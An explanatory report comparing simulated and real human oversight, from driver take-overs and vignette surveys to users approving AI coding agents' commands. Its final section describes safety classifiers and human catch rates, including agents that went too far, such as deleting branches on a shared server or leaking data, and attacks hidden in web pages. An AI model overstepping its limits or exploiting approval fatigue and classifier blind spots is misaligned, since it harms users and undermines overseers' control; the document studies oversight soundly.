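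Researchers can compare operators' responses in simulators and on duty by timing the same action in both settings. In the 1980s, researchers did this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, calibrating operators' response times in simulators against field data (NUREG/CR-3092). Shirley and Smidts, by contrast, had to assume the control room values when they converted their students' times.

A calibration uses the ratio of plant time to simulator time. If crews take an average of 60 seconds to start a pump in the simulator and 90 seconds in the plant, that ratio is 1.5. An engineer might then multiply the simulator time for a different action by 1.5 to estimate how long it would take in the plant.

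This works only if the ratio is similar for different actions. It may be close to 1 for a response that operators practise every month and much higher for an unfamiliar failure that they first have to diagnose. The engineer most needs an estimate for severe accidents, but these are so rare that there are few real response times to compare, and the best field data are likely to be for more ordinary actions.

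Plant records can also give misleading response times. A log may show when an alarm sounded and when an operator pressed a switch, but the operator may have noticed the problem before the alarm or deliberately waited for a colleague to check a valve. Simulator times need the same starting point as plant times, or the ratio between them will partly reflect differences in record keeping, as in the comparison of TCAS studies.

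An average ratio also doesn't show how long the slowest crews take. Suppose five crews take 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 seconds in the simulator, and five crews in the plant take 50, 60, 70, 90 and 180 seconds. The averages are 60 and 90, so the ratio is again 1.5. Multiplying the slowest simulator time by 1.5 gives 105 seconds, but the slowest crew in the plant took 180. If a safety system allowed operators two minutes before damage began, the calibrated simulator times would wrongly suggest that all five crews would respond in time.

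## Do drivers take back control on the road as they do in a simulator?

Driving allows a more direct comparison than flying or running a nuclear plant, because researchers can set almost the same task in a simulator, on a closed test track and on a public road. In this task, the driver takes back control from a car that has been driving itself. Usually the car issues an alert called a *take-over request*, such as a voice saying "please resume control", and the driver then steers, brakes or presses a button. Researchers record the *take-over time*, which runs from the request to that action. Some also measure how well the driver controls the car afterwards, including how sharply the driver swerves and whether the car hits anything.

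In *assisted driving*, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching the road. In *automated driving*, the driver may look away or play a game until the car issues a request to take back control.

### A simulator and a motorway

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared how drivers took back control in a simulator and in traffic. Twenty-six people drove the simulator, a full Jaguar cab facing a projected motorway. Another 12 drove a Tesla with Autopilot on along two English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, both groups received a spoken and visual request either to hand control to the car or to take it back.

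| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Taking back control, median | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Taking back control, slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |
| Handing control to the car, median | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Drivers took back control about 1.5 seconds faster on the motorway than in the simulator, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. Eriksson and colleagues still concluded that there was strong evidence of relative validity, mainly because take-over times in the two settings correlated at 0.97.

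That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Different people drove in the two settings, so the researchers paired each Tesla driver with a similar simulator driver. They then pooled the times for each setting and sorted both lists from fastest to slowest before correlating them. Sorting almost guarantees a high correlation. Suppose five simulator drivers take 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 seconds, and their partners on the road take 4, 9, 2, 3 and 3. The correlation is −0.36, but after sorting it is 0.99. The published figure therefore shows that the two sets of times had similar distributions, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones, but not that someone who is quick in the simulator will be quick on the road.

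This study provides only one ranking of conditions for testing relative validity. In the simulator, drivers took slightly longer to take back control than to give it up, but on the motorway they were slightly quicker to take it back. These differences may be due to chance, but they don't support the claim that the simulator ranks conditions correctly.

The simulator may not account for all of the 1.5-second difference. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen in the centre of the car, whereas Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk beside the wheel. The Tesla drivers had also completed extra training required by the insurer and had used driver assistance before. Eriksson and colleagues think these differences mattered less than the setting, because earlier studies of other in-car tasks had found that drivers responded faster on the road by a similar amount. The Tesla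 drivers may also have felt more at risk on the motorway.

The median time to take back control on the motorway was about 68 percent of the simulator median. Both medians come from calm handovers in which drivers could wait until they felt safe. Nobody knows whether this ratio holds in an emergency, so it would be unwise to use it to convert other simulator times.

### Ratings and eye movements

In *Validation of a driving simulator for research into human factors issues* (2019), Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues at Monash University asked 20 people to rate situations on a real drive and a simulated one. Participants said how willing they were to resume control from an automated car and how safe they felt. The ratings were similar in both settings, which suggests that the simulator gave people a realistic impression of the situations. But the study did not compare how quickly or how well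 people took control in the two settings.

A simulator can also be accurate for one kind of behaviour and misleading for another. In *Behavioural validity of driving simulators for prototype HMI evaluation*, Spyridakos, Merat and Boer (2020) combined their own simulated and real drives with earlier research to produce a "validity matrix", which rates different types of simulator separately on each measure of driving behaviour. They were studying in-car displays and controls, so the matrix does not show how valid simulators are for take-overs. A similar matrix for take-overs would be more useful than calling a simulator "valid" in general.

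Robbins, Allen and Chapman, in *Comparing drivers’ visual attention at Junctions in Real and Simulated Environments*, had the same people drive through real junctions in Nottingham and through simulated copies of them. Drivers moved their heads about as often and as far in both. In the simulator, however, they looked at each point for longer, particularly at easy junctions controlled by traffic lights. The researchers interpret this as drivers being less visually engaged with the simulated scene when they had little to do. These people were steering for themselves, but supervising a car on a quiet motorway is also undemanding, so a simulator may be least accurate in reproducing the visual attention that supervision depends on.

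### Take-over times in 129 studies

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The realism of the setting made no significant difference, with averages of 2.67 seconds in basic simulators, 2.84 in intermediate ones and 2.57 in the most realistic category.

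This does not show that people respond equally fast on the road and in a simulator, because the most realistic category contained 40 studies in moving simulators and only five in real cars. If drivers in real cars were 1.5 seconds faster and every study counted equally, those five would lower the category's average by only 1.5 × 5/45, or about 0.17 seconds. An effect as large as the one on the English motorways could easily go unnoticed.

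Other features of a study can change the result by as much as the setting did in Eriksson and colleagues' comparison:

| Change in the study | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Drivers have more time before they must act | 1.35 s slower |
| Drivers are holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Drivers are taking over for the second time, not the first | 1.00 s faster |
| The car issues a take-over request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
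| Drivers can anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |

It is therefore risky to compare a simulator study from one laboratory with a road study from another. For example, the motorway drivers were in no hurry, and their median of 3.08 seconds is close to the 2.96 seconds that an earlier review found for urgent take-overs, mostly in simulators. Because the urgency differed, the similarity is not evidence of absolute validity.

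Eriksson and colleagues' drivers also had practice, taking back control about 12 times in 20 minutes, so both medians are a poor guide to a driver's first response.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their averages leave out people who never responded, and that crashes depend on the slowest responses rather than the average.

### Control after the take-over

A driver can take over quickly without being ready. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes a public road experiment in which drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after the take-over request. A study that stopped measuring when the driver pressed the button to take over would have missed this.

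Simulator studies have found that people steer later and more sharply after a period of automation than when they have been driving all along. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same problems in a real car on a test track. Seventeen Volvo employees played a game on a tablet while a driver in the back seat secretly controlled the car. After 4.5 or 14 minutes, the car issued a take-over request, and a few seconds later the car in front moved aside to reveal a road-work zone marked with cones.

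No driver crashed. Drivers began steering slightly earlier than they had when driving manually, and their peak accelerations were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high. Two earlier simulator studies had reported increases of 1.7 to 3 times, although they measured acceleration in different ways.

The simulators may have exaggerated the problem, but the timing of the request could also explain the difference. In the earlier studies, the request came at the same moment as the hazard. If an obstacle appears seven seconds ahead and a driver needs three seconds to put down a tablet and take the wheel, that driver has four seconds left to avoid it, while someone already driving has all seven. On the test track, most drivers had their hands on the wheel and the automation switched off before they saw the cones. They had also practised driving through the cones. To separate these explanations, researchers would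 have to use the same timing and amount of practice in a simulator and on a track.

The track test also shows how a small design detail can affect take-over times. The average was 2.91 seconds after the short period of automation and 3.53 seconds after the long one. Much of the difference came from four drivers who released the take-over buttons too soon after the long period and had to try again. Without them, the average was 3.12 seconds, so the slower take-overs may not mean that people had become drowsy or less attentive.

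### When the car gives no warning

Most take-over studies on public roads involve planned, safe handovers with an alert. The Tesla drivers had a safety driver beside them, ready to prompt them or press an emergency stop. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues tested take-over requests in real traffic jams, but their participants were eight professional driving assessors. Because of these necessary precautions, the studies provide little evidence of how an ordinary driver would respond to a silent failure.

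Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2015 Google report in which professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond to 272 real failures of the company's prototypes on public roads. Those drivers knew they were testing an unfinished system, so their speed is a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary owner would respond after months without a failure.

Simulator research also has limits. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that most take-over studies bear little resemblance to real automated driving, and that researchers keep running them partly for convenience. The criticism comes from inside the field, since Stanton worked on the motorway comparison and de Winter on the review of 129 studies.

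A test track is a compromise, because researchers can stage a failure in a real car without endangering anyone. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a car that drove almost perfectly behind another car for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either a garbage bag or a stationary balloon made to look like a car. The test car did not brake, steer or warn the driver.

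Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The researchers had told them that the car might not handle objects in the lane and that they had to step in when necessary. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and, in the groups that had to hold the wheel, their hands on it.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) examined the same drivers in more detail. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it. The car in front then hid it until about three seconds remained. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, about ten never began to steer, and none braked.

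| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Did not have to | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Met the balloon car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Met the garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. They detected the information but misinterpreted what it required them to do. An eye tracker would have recorded them as attentive. Someone overseeing an AI agent could make the same mistake by watching it delete the wrong file and assuming it was about to correct itself.

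The link with trust is less certain than the table suggests, because drivers rated their trust after the event. A driver who had just hit a balloon car might explain the crash by saying they had trusted the automation. The groups are also too small to rule out a moderate benefit from keeping hands on the wheel.

Pipkorn and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that stops working as designed, so they would not apply the term here. This car had a limitation that the researchers had explained in advance. But the drivers got no warning at that moment that the car would not act. A true malfunction might be harder to handle, because no one would have explained it to the drivers beforehand.

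Drivers did much better when the car alerted them. Pipkorn's thesis reports a later track experiment with the same kind of obstacle, in which an automated car issued a take-over request either 18 or 9 seconds before the potential collision, and nobody crashed. The experiments also differed in that drivers in the second had switched off the automation before the obstacle appeared and knew they were in charge. Even so, the contrast shows why success in planned handovers isn't evidence that drivers will cope when no request comes.

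The 28 percent is not an estimate of how often drivers would crash in traffic. With 76 drivers, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 19 to 39 percent, which covers only chance variation. The drivers were Volvo employees driving a Volvo, which may have made them trust the car more. They also had a researcher in the back seat, and some may have assumed that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous.

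Researchers could stage the same 30 minutes and the same obstacle in a simulator to see whether a similar share of drivers crashed, but they could not ethically repeat the test in traffic. For evidence from traffic, they have to rely on investigations of real crashes. Pipkorn notes that official reports on several crashes in assisted driving describe drivers who had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods and did not step in when the system failed to avoid a hazard. These reports show that such failures happen outside experiments, but not how often, because nobody counts the drivers who noticed in time and steered away.

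## Do answers to written scenarios predict what people do?

Written scenarios record only what people say they would do, but researchers can inexpensively put the same question to thousands of people, including professionals who could not spare a day for a simulator.

### How a vignette experiment works

A *vignette* is a short description of a situation. In a vignette experiment, also called a factorial survey, researchers randomly vary features of the description to estimate how much each feature affects people's choices.

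Suppose participants read that an AI agent wants permission to delete some of their email. Half read that it wants to delete 12 messages, and half that it wants to delete 400. Half of each group read that they have a backup, and the rest that they don't. The agent has made either one mistake this week or none, and it calls the messages either duplicates or old newsletters, which makes 16 versions in all.

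If 800 people each read one version, about 400 will read one with a backup and 400 will read one without. Suppose 70 percent of the first group would approve the request, compared with 45 percent of the second. The backup was assigned at random, and the other three features are spread about evenly across both groups, so researchers can attribute the 25-point difference to the backup. They can estimate the effects of the other features from the same 800 answers.

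People answering a written scenario state what they intend to do, and they give the request their full attention. They are told details that an operator would have to notice. If a vignette describes a school bus with flashing red lights, almost everyone will correctly answer that its signals are active, because they don't have to find the lights in a picture. They also have no time limit, no habit of approving requests, and nothing to lose if they are wrong.

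The difference between what people intend and what they do is called the *intention-behaviour gap*. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, give two reasons for it. People may lack control over the outcome, as Summer Yue did when the command from her phone failed to stop OpenClaw. They may also be bad at predicting their own behaviour. Even so, Forster and Neugebauer cite a review of 441 vignette experiments in which 45 percent of the experiments aimed to approximate what people do.

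### Votes on citizenship

Until 2003, voters in some Swiss municipalities made real decisions in almost the same format as a vignette experiment. They voted by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Each voter received a leaflet with a short description of each applicant, including age, sex, country of origin, education and language skills.

*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these votes with a survey of 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities. Participants judged invented applicants with seven randomly varied features. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five formats. Some read about one applicant at a time, in a paragraph much like the leaflet. Others saw two applicants side by side in a table and accepted or rejected each one,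 or had to choose between them.

In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to fail than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The researchers compared 21 such effects with the survey's estimates:

| Survey format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Participants who accepted everyone |
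|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in paragraphs | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Two in a table, must choose one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| The same, mainly with students | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

The table with two applicants reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav origin almost exactly. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but it showed no clear effect of origin. Its average error is still only 4 points because most of the 21 effects were small in the real votes, so a format can have a low average error yet miss the most important effect.

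Hainmueller and colleagues think the formats differed mainly in how much effort participants put in. Some participants who accepted everyone may have meant it, but others probably clicked without reading. If a feature changes attentive people's choices by 20 points and half the participants don't read it, the measured effect is 10 points. Making people think about the choice seems to have helped more than copying the look of the leaflet.

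Even the best format underestimated rejections, predicting that voters would reject about 21 percent of the actual applicants when they rejected 37 percent. The survey therefore had good relative validity but poor absolute validity.

Studies of oversight that use students in place of operators could mislead. The sample of students and staff at a university in Zurich showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, so in this case using the wrong participants gave the wrong effects as well as the wrong numbers. The risk is probably smaller for tasks such as finding an urgent alarm on a screen.

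### Invitations to job interviews

Forster and Neugebauer found much less agreement between a survey and real decisions. They sent one fictitious application to each of 3,002 German employers advertising apprenticeships. They randomly gave each applicant a German or Turkish name, and some applicants had dropped out of higher education. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to take an online survey, without mentioning the applications. The 480 who completed it each judged eight invented applicants and said whom they would invite.

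| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | 7 points lower | No difference |
| Effect of having dropped out | 3 points higher, possibly by chance | 5 points lower |

This is nearly the reverse of the Swiss result. The survey's overall invitation rates were close to the real ones, perhaps by coincidence, but its estimates of the effects were wrong. Someone who checked only those rates would have thought the survey accurate.

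The survey results are hard to explain by employers hiding their prejudice from the researchers. The penalty for a Turkish name was missing even among employers who scored low on a measure of giving socially acceptable answers, and among those who spent longest on the survey. The survey was also wrong about dropping out, a much less sensitive subject.

Pickett (2025), in *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice*, argues that the two experiments were too different to compare. The survey included applicants with better and worse grades, and only 8 percent of its vignettes matched the real applications in grades, social background and education. An employer who sees large differences in grades may give less attention to names. The photographs and names also differed, and the survey was not anonymous.

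Forster and Neugebauer reply in *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments* (2025) that an exact match would not solve the problem, because real employers would still be choosing from a different pool of applicants. They consider this another weakness of vignettes, since researchers can hardly reproduce all the conditions of a real decision.

Pickett's objections mean the study can't show that employers answered differently *because* the applicants were imaginary. But a researcher who had used this survey to predict discrimination in hiring would have been wrong.

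In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold review 16 comparisons of vignettes with real behaviour and offer an explanation for the mixed results. When acting demands little of people or social norms are weak, vignettes often identify what influences people but overstate how often they act. When acting demands a lot and norms are strong, as in hiring, vignettes tend to be wrong about both. The Swiss votes fit this explanation because discrimination is a sensitive subject but voting demands almost nothing of the voter. The explanation rests on only 16 comparisons and needs testing on new ones.

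If vignettes predict behavior less well when a strong norm applies and following it takes effort, their value for studying AI oversight depends on the question. "Would you read every request before approving it?" is likely to be a poor fit, because everyone knows the right answer and reading takes time. Asking people to respond to one of two differently worded warnings involves a much weaker norm and much less effort, so a vignette is a more reliable guide to which wording works better.

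### Predicting what one person will do

The Swiss and German studies tested whether a survey finds the right effects across a group, not its predictive validity for individuals.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested whether a person's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what that person does. First, 192 students judged ten dilemmas about harming one person to save several. One to two weeks later, each student came to a laboratory and saw five mice in one cage and a single mouse in another. An experimenter said the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

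Among the students who only read about the mice, 34 percent said they would not press the button, while 16 percent of those in the laboratory did not press it. Students' answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what the readers said they would do (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no link), but the link with what students did in the laboratory was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.35).

Hypothetical answers may still be useful. The 95 percent confidence interval for the laboratory result, calculated from the published figures, is roughly 0.7 to 2.7, so the true link could be as strong as it was among the readers. Only about 31 students in the laboratory did not press the button, which left little variation to predict. In a reply to critics, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the two links did not differ significantly and that the study was too small to test the difference. Plunkett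 and Greene (2019), two of those critics, nevertheless agreed that studying hypothetical judgements can't replace studying real decisions.

Larger studies have since found a link, though not a strong one. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people decided whether two people or one other person would receive a real electric shock. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices, according to the study's abstract. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, describes the connection as "only very modest".

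Participants then faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that a person's first choice did not help predict the second. If a real decision can't predict the next one after circumstances change, a written answer probably can't either. An operator's circumstances also change, for example when they have just stopped an agent and found nothing wrong.

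Answers to written scenarios may still partly predict behavior years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, traced 301 people who had answered hypothetical dilemmas four to five years earlier. Their old answers helped to predict some of their choices about which other participants would lose a bonus payment. Each bonus was only $1, so the study provides little evidence about decisions with serious consequences.

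### What a correlation of 0.3 permits

Employers have collected far more evidence of this kind. A *situational judgement test* describes problems at work and asks people to choose or rate possible responses. McDaniel and colleagues (2001) combined 102 results from 10,640 people and estimated a correlation of 0.34 between test scores and job performance.

Later estimates are lower. *The validity of single response situational judgment tests* cites figures of 0.20 and 0.26 from a 2007 review. Its own analysis of 20 samples found 0.18, or 0.20 after statistical correction, for tests that give one response to rate for each problem. Such corrections are meant to account for imperfect data, such as unreliable measures of performance. According to SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, Sackett and colleagues argue that common corrections make selection tests look better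 than they are.

A correlation of 0.3 is therefore fairly generous. At that level, test scores account for 9 percent of the variation in performance (0.3² = 0.09). Suppose a company has 200 applicants to oversee its AI agents and takes the 100 with the highest scores. If scores and performance follow normal curves, about 60 of those 100 will rank in the top half of all applicants on actual job performance. Choosing at random would give about 50. For a company that hires many people, ten more good operators may easily justify the price of a test.

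The same correlation is of little use for forecasting one person's performance. Suppose operators catch 60 percent of an agent's errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Without a test, the company can expect 95 percent of operators to catch between about 31 and 89 percent of errors. If an applicant scores one standard deviation above average on the test, the forecast rises to 64.5 percent, but the range is still about 36 to 93 percent. It is even harder to predict whether that applicant will approve a particular dangerous request.

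The correlation also does not show that people do what they said they would do. McDaniel and colleagues found that scores on these tests had a correlation of 0.46 with general cognitive ability, so some high scorers may do well at work because they learn quickly, regardless of what they would do in the situations described. Job performance also covers months of varied work, so a test can predict it without predicting any single response.

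### AI advice in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a scenario to study how people respond to AI advice. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants tried to identify aircraft in an imaginary military setting. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

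The researchers looked for two opposite mistakes. *Automation bias* is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting its advice in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the advice is good.

This experiment comes closer to real behaviour than an ordinary vignette, because participants actually kept or changed their own answers rather than only predicting whether they would follow the advice. But they didn't have to notice that a decision was needed, and nobody would die if they made a mistake.

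People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. People's decisions also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be.

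The findings about difficulty and described competence need only relative validity, because they compare groups. If people follow advice more readily when they read that its source is highly competent, operators may well do the same, and a company should be careful how it describes a system to its staff. The experience curve also compares groups, but the researchers could not assign experience at random. People who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways, such as education, so the curve doesn't show that a training course would correct someone's automation bias.

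The survey can't show what share of wrong recommendations operators would accept on duty, or whether their reliance would grow over months of good advice. Those questions need evidence from real behaviour. The survey also leaves out fear. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the case of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Someone answering a survey at home may instead trust the same system too much.

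Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason military personnel would identify aircraft differently. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025 by running the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. A company could therefore misjudge its operators' automation bias if it relied on a public survey.

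The cadets' training is one possible explanation, although Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove it. Timing may also matter, because the public answered roughly two years earlier, when people had less experience with AI chatbots. The cadets were volunteers, 45 percent of those invited, and the academy's theme that year was "The Human and the Machine". Many of them may have known that relying too much on AI was the mistake to avoid, and that is easier to remember during a 12-minute survey than at the end of a long shift.

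Researchers could separate knowledge from habit by bringing the same cadets back for several hours of simulated work in which the advice is mostly good but occasionally wrong. If the cadets who resisted bad advice in the survey also caught more of those errors, the survey would predict behavior to some extent.

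## Do simulated approvals of AI agents' commands match real use?

Approving a coding agent's commands is one of the few oversight tasks for which there are both experiments and large records of everyday use. A coding agent writes software by giving commands to a computer, for example to edit a file, run a program or download something. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user to approve or refuse most of these actions before it takes them. Most commands are harmless, but a dangerous one could permanently delete files or send someone's passwords to a stranger.

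Companies have begun to let a second AI model decide whether to approve an agent's commands. In Anthropic's auto mode, a *classifier* reviews the commands and blocks those that look too risky. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. Whether this makes users safer depends on how many dangerous commands they caught when they reviewed commands themselves.

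### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They used the agent in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary permission request. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

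Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 12 to 16 percent, so the low rate is not a fluke of a small sample. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the tester alone refused six. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
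|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had worked alongside the classifier, they would have raised the combined catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The table covers only dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so nobody can calculate their *d′*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a separate dataset, a sample of the company's own work, so it was not simply blocking everything.

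Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers assigned each session's length or randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If they did neither, the drop could have another cause.

Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 30 percent of dangerous commands, the other half are hasty and refuse 4 percent, and nobody gets tired. Early in the session, the testers together refuse 17 percent. But hasty testers get through more prompts. If they make up 96 percent of the testers who see a dangerous command after the 50th prompt, the refusal rate there is about 5 percent.

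Researchers could separate fatigue from haste by randomly assigning testers to see the command at the 10th or the 60th prompt, and continuing every session past the 60th. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise.

### Someone else's code

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a file. Some may also have assumed, correctly, that the study would not let them do any damage.

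The testers also knew less than a real user would. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they respond to permission requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and where it was running. A tester in an unfamiliar environment has less of this information than a developer who set the task and knows what is in each folder.

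This matters because real mistakes are often less obvious than a "clearly dangerous" command. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old working copies of the code. The agent tried to delete copies on a shared server, which would be routine if the user wanted that but dangerous if they meant only the copies on their own computer.

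Anthropic's tests of the earlier classifier suggest that real cases are harder to catch than artificial ones. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, but 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With only 52 actions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the second figure is about 9 to 29 percent. A classifier doesn't get tired or suspect that it is being tested, so the difference probably comes from the commands themselves. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

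Users know what they agreed to, so they may do better relative to the classifier on real mistakes than the testers did on planted ones. Anthropic wrote in the earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic was also justifying a product change that lets its agent work for longer without interruption. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, written the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for approval do not keep people safe. He asked for more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode had stopped every attack in a test using instructions hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to want the details missing from the 13.6 percent result, especially the wording of the commands and the number of safe ones that testers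 refused, though it doesn't make the figure wrong.

### Sixty seconds to stop a rogue agent

In a browser game published by the software blog scalex.dev, players have 60 seconds to approve or refuse an agent's commands. The average player caught 66.3 percent of the threats, nearly five times the rate in Anthropic's study, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. About 34 percent of the commands were threats. People have played the game more than 40,000 times and made 409,000 decisions, or about ten per run.

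Players did this partly by blocking many safe commands. They blocked a command to clear out old build files 45 percent of the time, and one to connect to a company's internal software store 59 percent of the time. Players caught every threat, typically three or four, in 35.2 percent of runs. They did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands in only 20.8 percent of runs. In another 7 percent, they approved everything.

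Players missed 11.7 percent of obviously destructive commands, but 35 percent of those that went outside the project, for example to read stored passwords. The command they missed most often had an ordinary name but ran a script hidden in the project. 
Of all players, 64.7 percent approved it, even though the log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address. These comparisons depend only on relative validity, so they are more likely to carry over to real work than the overall 66.3 percent.

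Even so, the ranking does not match what developers say about themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approve seven types of action without close review. The users said they were most careful about requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which only 21 percent often approved without close review. Perhaps people mean to check such requests but don't recognise them. The players were also in a hurry, while the developers were describing their usual habits.

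The game's figures are rough. Some of its "threats" are debatable, such as a command to read a settings file where only some developers keep passwords. The same person could play many times, and a few people submitted forged scores.

### Why the catch rates are so different

A third experiment falls between the other two in how it prepared people for trouble. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the task required. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

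| | Anthropic's testers | Browser game | Yan's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what | Knew they had to find dangerous commands | Had just answered questions about permissions |
| Share of requests they should refuse | One per session | About 34% | 39% |
| Time limit | None reported | 60 seconds per run | None reported |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 66.3% | 59.6% |
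| Safe or necessary requests refused | Not reported | 43–59% for three examples | 5.9% |

The game gave players the clearest warning. Its introductory page, scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, tells readers that they are "the last line of defense" and asks how well they can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, so they had code to think about and no particular reason to look for danger.

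Threats were also far more common in the game, which makes people more willing to block. One of Anthropic's testers who met the planted command after 50 ordinary prompts had seen one dangerous request in 51. The game froze for a couple of seconds after each mistake, so players learned at once when they were wrong, while Anthropic's testers could approve every prompt and never find out that one had been dangerous.

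A change in willingness to block could explain the whole gap. Suppose Ines, from the signal detection example, became so reluctant to block that she stopped only 1 percent of safe requests instead of 20 percent. With the same sensitivity, she would catch about 14 percent of dangerous requests instead of 66 percent, a drop from roughly the players' catch rate to the testers'.

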